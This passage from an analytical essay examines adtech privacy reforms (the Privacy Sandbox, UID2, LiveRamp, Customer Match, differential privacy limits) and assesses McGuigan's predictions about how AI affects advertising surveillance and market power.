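AdNauseam is harder to use in Chrome. Since the ban, people have had to install and update the extension by hand, using steps like those in NewReleases' *github dhowe/AdNauseam v3.25.2*. Tech Times' *Google Kills uBlock Origin in Chrome June 30* (2026) reported that Chrome 150, due that day, would remove the last way to run extensions built to Manifest V2, an older technical standard. Firefox-Stats listed AdNauseam's Firefox version under that standard in October 2024. Unless the makers have since rebuilt it, the extension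 won't run in current versions of Chrome. Firefox supports both the old and new standards, according to Neowin (2026), and Brave, which is based on the same code as Chrome, still appeared to run the older extensions in June.

Google has had almost six years since McGuigan's article to improve its filters, so it may no longer charge for the clicks.

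## Do privacy reforms and AI reduce surveillance in advertising?

From about 2020, the advertising industry expected to lose third-party cookies, which it used to follow people from site to site. Apple and Mozilla had restricted these cookies in their browsers, and Google had promised to do the same in Chrome. Companies began building replacements and advertised them as better for privacy. McGuigan and several co-authors studied these replacements and found that fewer companies can use them to follow a person around the web, but those that can may be able to do it for longer.

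### Google's promise

In 2019 Google announced the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools inside Chrome for targeting and measuring ads without third-party cookies. One early idea was to let advertisers target groups of people with similar interests instead of individuals.

According to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, the plan went badly from the start. Google owns the browser and a huge advertising business, and other adtech companies suspected that it would give itself an advantage. Britain's competition regulator also questioned the plan. Google kept postponing the end of cookies, announced in April 2025 that it would not turn them off by default, and retired the Sandbox that autumn. One publisher told Digiday that if "you make something more private, it becomes less addressable and less measurable".

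This result fits McGuigan's view that the industry can't easily give up identifying people. It fits less well with the idea that the biggest company can redesign advertising to suit itself, since Google spent more than five years on the project and then dropped it. The episode also shows that privacy and competition can conflict, because scrutiny that may have stopped Google from gaining an advantage also helped keep third-party cookies in Chrome.

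### Three ways to keep the data

In 2019 Nora Draper and McGuigan's former supervisor, Joseph Turow, wrote about "digital resignation", the feeling that trying to control one's own data is useless. They argued that companies encourage this feeling. In *The after party* (2023), McGuigan, West and colleagues described how companies were resigning themselves to privacy, which they called "cynical resignation". Companies accept that they must offer something called privacy, but they still need data about people to target and measure ads. The paper names three manoeuvres.

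"Sanitizing surveillance" means using computing techniques to hide personal details while ads work much as before. With a data clean room, for example, a shop and a newspaper can find out how many of the newspaper's readers bought boots without either giving the other its customer list. According to AdExchanger's *The 2024 Privacy Trends We’ll Be Keeping An Eye On In 2025*, most clean rooms rely on cryptography that keeps each side's data private. This protects readers from one kind of exposure, but the advertising system still uses data about their purchases. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, applied the term to 16 drivers of highly automated cars, 12 of them in Teslas. The drivers worried about companies sharing their data but mostly accepted that the manufacturer collected it.

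"Party-hopping" means turning third-party data into first-party data. A tracking company can run its code on a newspaper's site so that the cookie belongs to the newspaper, and a browser that blocks only third-party cookies will allow it. The practice is common enough that researchers have built tools to detect it. One of them, CookieGraph, identifies these tracking cookies with 93 per cent accuracy, according to the dissertation *Safeguarding Privacy in an Evolving Web Tracking Ecosystem*.

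"Sabotage" means using privacy measures to put competitors at a disadvantage. Apple's rule that apps must ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps may be an example. French regulators fined Apple €150 million over its privacy rules in 2025, Digiday reported. But the fine alone doesn't show that Apple set out to sabotage anybody, because a rule can hurt competitors and still spare people some tracking.

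McGuigan and his co-authors called the pattern a policy failure because governments had left the underlying business alone, so companies wrote reforms that suited themselves. They also thought the largest companies might benefit, since these companies hold the most first-party data and have the computing power to estimate what they can no longer observe.

### What the companies meant by privacy

In *Private attributes* (2025), McGuigan, Sivan-Sevilla and colleagues examined how Meta, Google and Apple each proposed to handle attribution, the step that links a purchase to an ad, with less risk to privacy. They found that the companies defined privacy mainly as anonymity, limits on who can access a person's information, and stopping third parties from tracking people.

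The team preferred Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", in which information is private when it moves in ways that suit the setting it came from. Suppose a shop learns from an ad system that 50 unnamed people bought boots after seeing its ad. By the companies' definitions, the buyers have kept their privacy. Under Nissenbaum's theory, their privacy also depends on whether it is appropriate to use their purchases as evidence about advertising at all. The team argued that the proposals fall short of meaningful privacy and use the language of privacy to advance the companies' commercial interests.

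The criticism is fair, but anonymity protects buyers more than it suggests. A thief who steals a report of 50 sales learns nothing about any one buyer, but a stolen list of names and purchases could embarrass all of them. Contextual integrity is also hard to apply without evidence of what people expect, and shoppers may well disagree about whether a shop should count its sales this way.

### Following an email address

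The team's most detailed evidence is about identifiers made from email addresses and phone numbers. In *‘Cookie-less’ identification for/against privacy?*, Sivan-Sevilla, Parham and McGuigan (2025) first reviewed the literature on third-party cookies. They found 287 articles, added others that cited these or were cited by them, and kept 67 that discussed privacy. From those they derived five concerns about the cookies: tracking across sites, tracking over time, the difficulty of opting out, the difficulty of finding out who is tracking, and targeting by sensitive traits such as race or religion.

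They then checked three replacements against the list, using technical documents, published code and the trade press. The first was Unified ID 2.0 (UID2) from The Trade Desk, which makes software advertisers use to buy ads.

Suppose the woman who looked at walking boots logs in to a newspaper's site with her email address and agrees to targeted ads. The newspaper passes the address to a UID2 operator, a service that manages the identifiers. The operator adds secret random data, called a salt, and runs the result through a hash function, which turns text into a string of characters that is very hard to reverse. This string is her "raw" identifier, and the same address and salt always produce the same one.

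The operator then encrypts the raw identifier to make a token, which goes out with the newspaper's request for bids. Another newspaper in the scheme gets a different token for her, and the tokens keep changing, so a company that only watches the auctions can't use them to build a profile. But approved bidding platforms have keys to decrypt the tokens. If the boot shop has her address from an earlier order, it can have that address converted into a UID2 as well. A platform bidding for the shop can then match the two identifiers and offer more to show her an ad.

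The newspaper never gives the shop her email address. Hashing hides the address but isn't meant to stop the system from recognising her, since that would make the system useless to advertisers.

The other two start with data from the advertiser. LiveRamp, a company that matches customer lists, combines email addresses, postal addresses, phone numbers and device identifiers into a single RampID for each person, which advertisers can use on more than 500 partner platforms. With Google's Customer Match, an advertiser uploads a file of names and contact details, and Google looks for the same people among its account holders. The advertiser can then show them ads on Search, Gmail, YouTube and other sites that carry Google's ads.

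The clearest improvement was in tracking across sites. All three systems still allow it, but encryption limits who can do it. UID2's operator can recognise a person across the participating sites, while outsiders see only changing tokens. With cookies, dozens of companies could each recognise the same person and then swap identifiers. One study the team reviewed found that this swapping happened about once in every 68 page requests.

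Tracking over time may get worse because people delete their cookies but seldom change their email address or phone number, which shops also use in their offline records. The difference is limited, though, since some trackers had learned to recreate deleted cookies and others set cookies to last more than 20 years. Sivan-Sevilla and colleagues note that services such as Apple's Hide My Email, which gives out a substitute address, can help, but doubt that most people will keep themselves disguised for long.

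Opting out should be easier, because all three systems let people refuse and can pass the refusal to every company in the auction. This improves on cookies. Earlier researchers found that 49 per cent of European websites set a cookie before the visitor agreed to anything. But a newspaper can still lock out readers who refuse. Google's documents also don't explain how people can control what happens to their details when an advertiser uploads them to Customer Match.

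The companies promise to tell people more about who is tracking them, but the team couldn't work out what people would see. The team thinks it is almost impossible to say accurately who is tracking someone at any given moment, because so many companies take part in the bidding.

The last concern, sensitive targeting, is the most serious. If a social media platform forbids advertisers to target people by race, an advertiser whose customer file records race can still upload only the Black customers' email addresses and ask the platform to find similar people. The platform receives a list of addresses that doesn't mention race. The team found no mechanism in any of the three systems to check how an advertiser had made its list.

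Advertisers could already do this, and the team cites earlier research that found uploaded lists that broke platforms' rules. The team adds that these systems will make it more common by giving advertisers a reason to collect more data about their customers. That is likely, but the team didn't measure how often it happens.

### How bad is that?

Sivan-Sevilla and colleagues conclude that the new systems make "very little progress, if any" on privacy. This is too harsh given their own evidence, since fewer trackers and a working way to refuse would be worth something. The comparison is also uneven, because much of the evidence on cookies comes from measurements of what trackers did, while the evidence on the replacements comes mostly from documents about what those systems can do. Sivan-Sevilla and colleagues admit that the documents leave out important details, that the companies told them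 little more when asked, and that their findings "may not have a long shelf life".

They also don't estimate how many people each system covers. A third-party cookie works on anybody whose browser accepts it, but UID2 needs a login. If only a fifth of a newspaper's readers log in, UID2 could identify those readers more reliably but miss all the others. If third-party cookies had disappeared, tracking might have fallen overall. Google kept them, so advertisers can use both in Chrome, which makes the team's pessimism easier to defend now than when they began.

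The advertising industry's main defence is that first-party data comes from a relationship the customer chose. The data company Experian, in *First-party vs. third-party data onboarding in the era of CMNs*, describes it as data a brand earns "through trusted relationships" and with consent. Publishers add that advertising pays for articles people read for free. These are good reasons for a shop to keep its customers' addresses, but weaker reasons for matching the address a customer gave for a delivery with the one she uses to read the news.

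Some of the industry's changes reduce risk. AdExchanger's *Rest In Privacy, Sandbox* reports that Google made "confidential matching" the default for Customer Match, so Google compares the lists in a protected computing environment. This should make the lists harder to misuse, but the advertiser still reaches the same people.

Sivan-Sevilla and colleagues argue that regulators should instead limit what advertisers collect, what they infer from data people gave in another setting, and how they assemble audiences.

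### Can targeted advertising be private?

Hogan, Chator and colleagues (2025) proved in *Making Sense of Private Advertising* that no useful system of targeted advertising can be perfectly private, however good its cryptography. The obstacle is the reports that advertisers receive.

In their main example, a company that sells meal kits runs two ads for busy people, one with a toddler and one without. If the toddler ad sells more, the company learns that this audience probably includes many parents. It can test another guess in each later campaign.

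A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to prevent. Suppose 3 per cent of parents and 1 per cent of other people buy after seeing the toddler ad. If 10,000 people see it and 20 per cent of them are parents, the company can expect 140 sales. If 60 per cent are parents, it can expect 220. The usual protection, differential privacy, adds a random number to the total so that nobody can tell whether a particular person bought. An error of about ten is enough for that, but it leaves the gap of 80 easy to see. A much larger error would hide the gap, but then the company couldn't rely on the report to choose between its ads.

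Differential privacy slows advertisers down because they need a larger campaign to learn the same thing. The information that still leaks matters more for some audiences than for others. Few people would mind a company learning that busy people have toddlers, but data companies also sell audiences such as "heavy buyers of pregnancy tests".

The proof supports McGuigan's doubts about technical fixes. Gabriel Kaptchuk, a co-author, told Maryland Today (*Targeted Ads Come with Unavoidable Privacy Trade-Offs, UMD Study Finds*) that "simply throwing privacy-enhancing technologies at the problem won't work". But the proof also makes perfect privacy a poor standard for judging adtech, because even ads matched to the content of a page, which privacy advocates generally prefer, can leak information about their audience. Hogan and colleagues think such ads are probably private enough, and they use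 Nissenbaum's theory to argue that designers should consider how sensitive the information is as well as how much of it leaks.

### McGuigan's predictions about AI

In a single short answer about AI in his 2023 interview with Reissman, McGuigan said he expected "a lot of surveillance and discrimination processes" to intensify. He said that companies were already promoting AI as a solution to adtech's privacy problems, but that it wouldn't fix them. He thought the excitement was likely to enrich dominant companies that control data, computing power and other infrastructure. He called it "the latest act in a long-running play" that included the industry's promises about computers in the 1950s and 1960s. He gave no dates or amounts, so his predictions are hard to check precisely.

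The claim about surveillance has held up well. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether language models could work out personal details from what people had written on Reddit. The models guessed traits such as location, income and sex with up to 85 per cent accuracy, at a hundredth of the cost of using people. Removing identifying details from the text did not prevent these guesses. A company that once needed a record of someone's browsing could now learn a good deal from a few paragraphs of their writing. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, chose the study for its *Privacy Papers for Policymakers 2023* (2024), which also gave *The after party* an honorable mention.

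Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise ads, which is close to what McGuigan predicted. AI also gives companies a new reason, unrelated to ads, to collect data. Ten of the 16 drivers Perry and Ammari interviewed thought their cars had to collect data for the software to improve.

There is less evidence that AI has made discrimination worse. Software that finds people similar to an advertiser's customers can reproduce a racial pattern in the original list, as in the social media example. But showing that this has become more common would require measurements from before and after advertisers adopted AI.

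McGuigan was also right that AI would not solve the privacy problem, at least in the strict sense, because the proof applies to all useful systems of targeted advertising, including those that use AI. A company could still use AI to rely less on individual records, for instance by estimating sales from totals. That might improve privacy even though some information would leak.

His prediction about market power is harder to judge. *Superplatform* (Caliskan, MacKenzie and McGowan, 2026) draws on 140 interviews with people in the business to describe how Google runs the exchange, represents buyers and sellers, and sells space on its own services. Two American judges have found its practices monopolistic. Google therefore has the kind of control McGuigan had in mind, but it built most of it before the current AI boom, so Google's size is not evidence that AI made it richer. AI has also brought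 in new competitors such as OpenAI, which had no advertising business in 2023 and began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. If OpenAI takes a large share of the market from Google and Meta, McGuigan will have been right that data and computing power bring in the money but wrong about which companies would get it.
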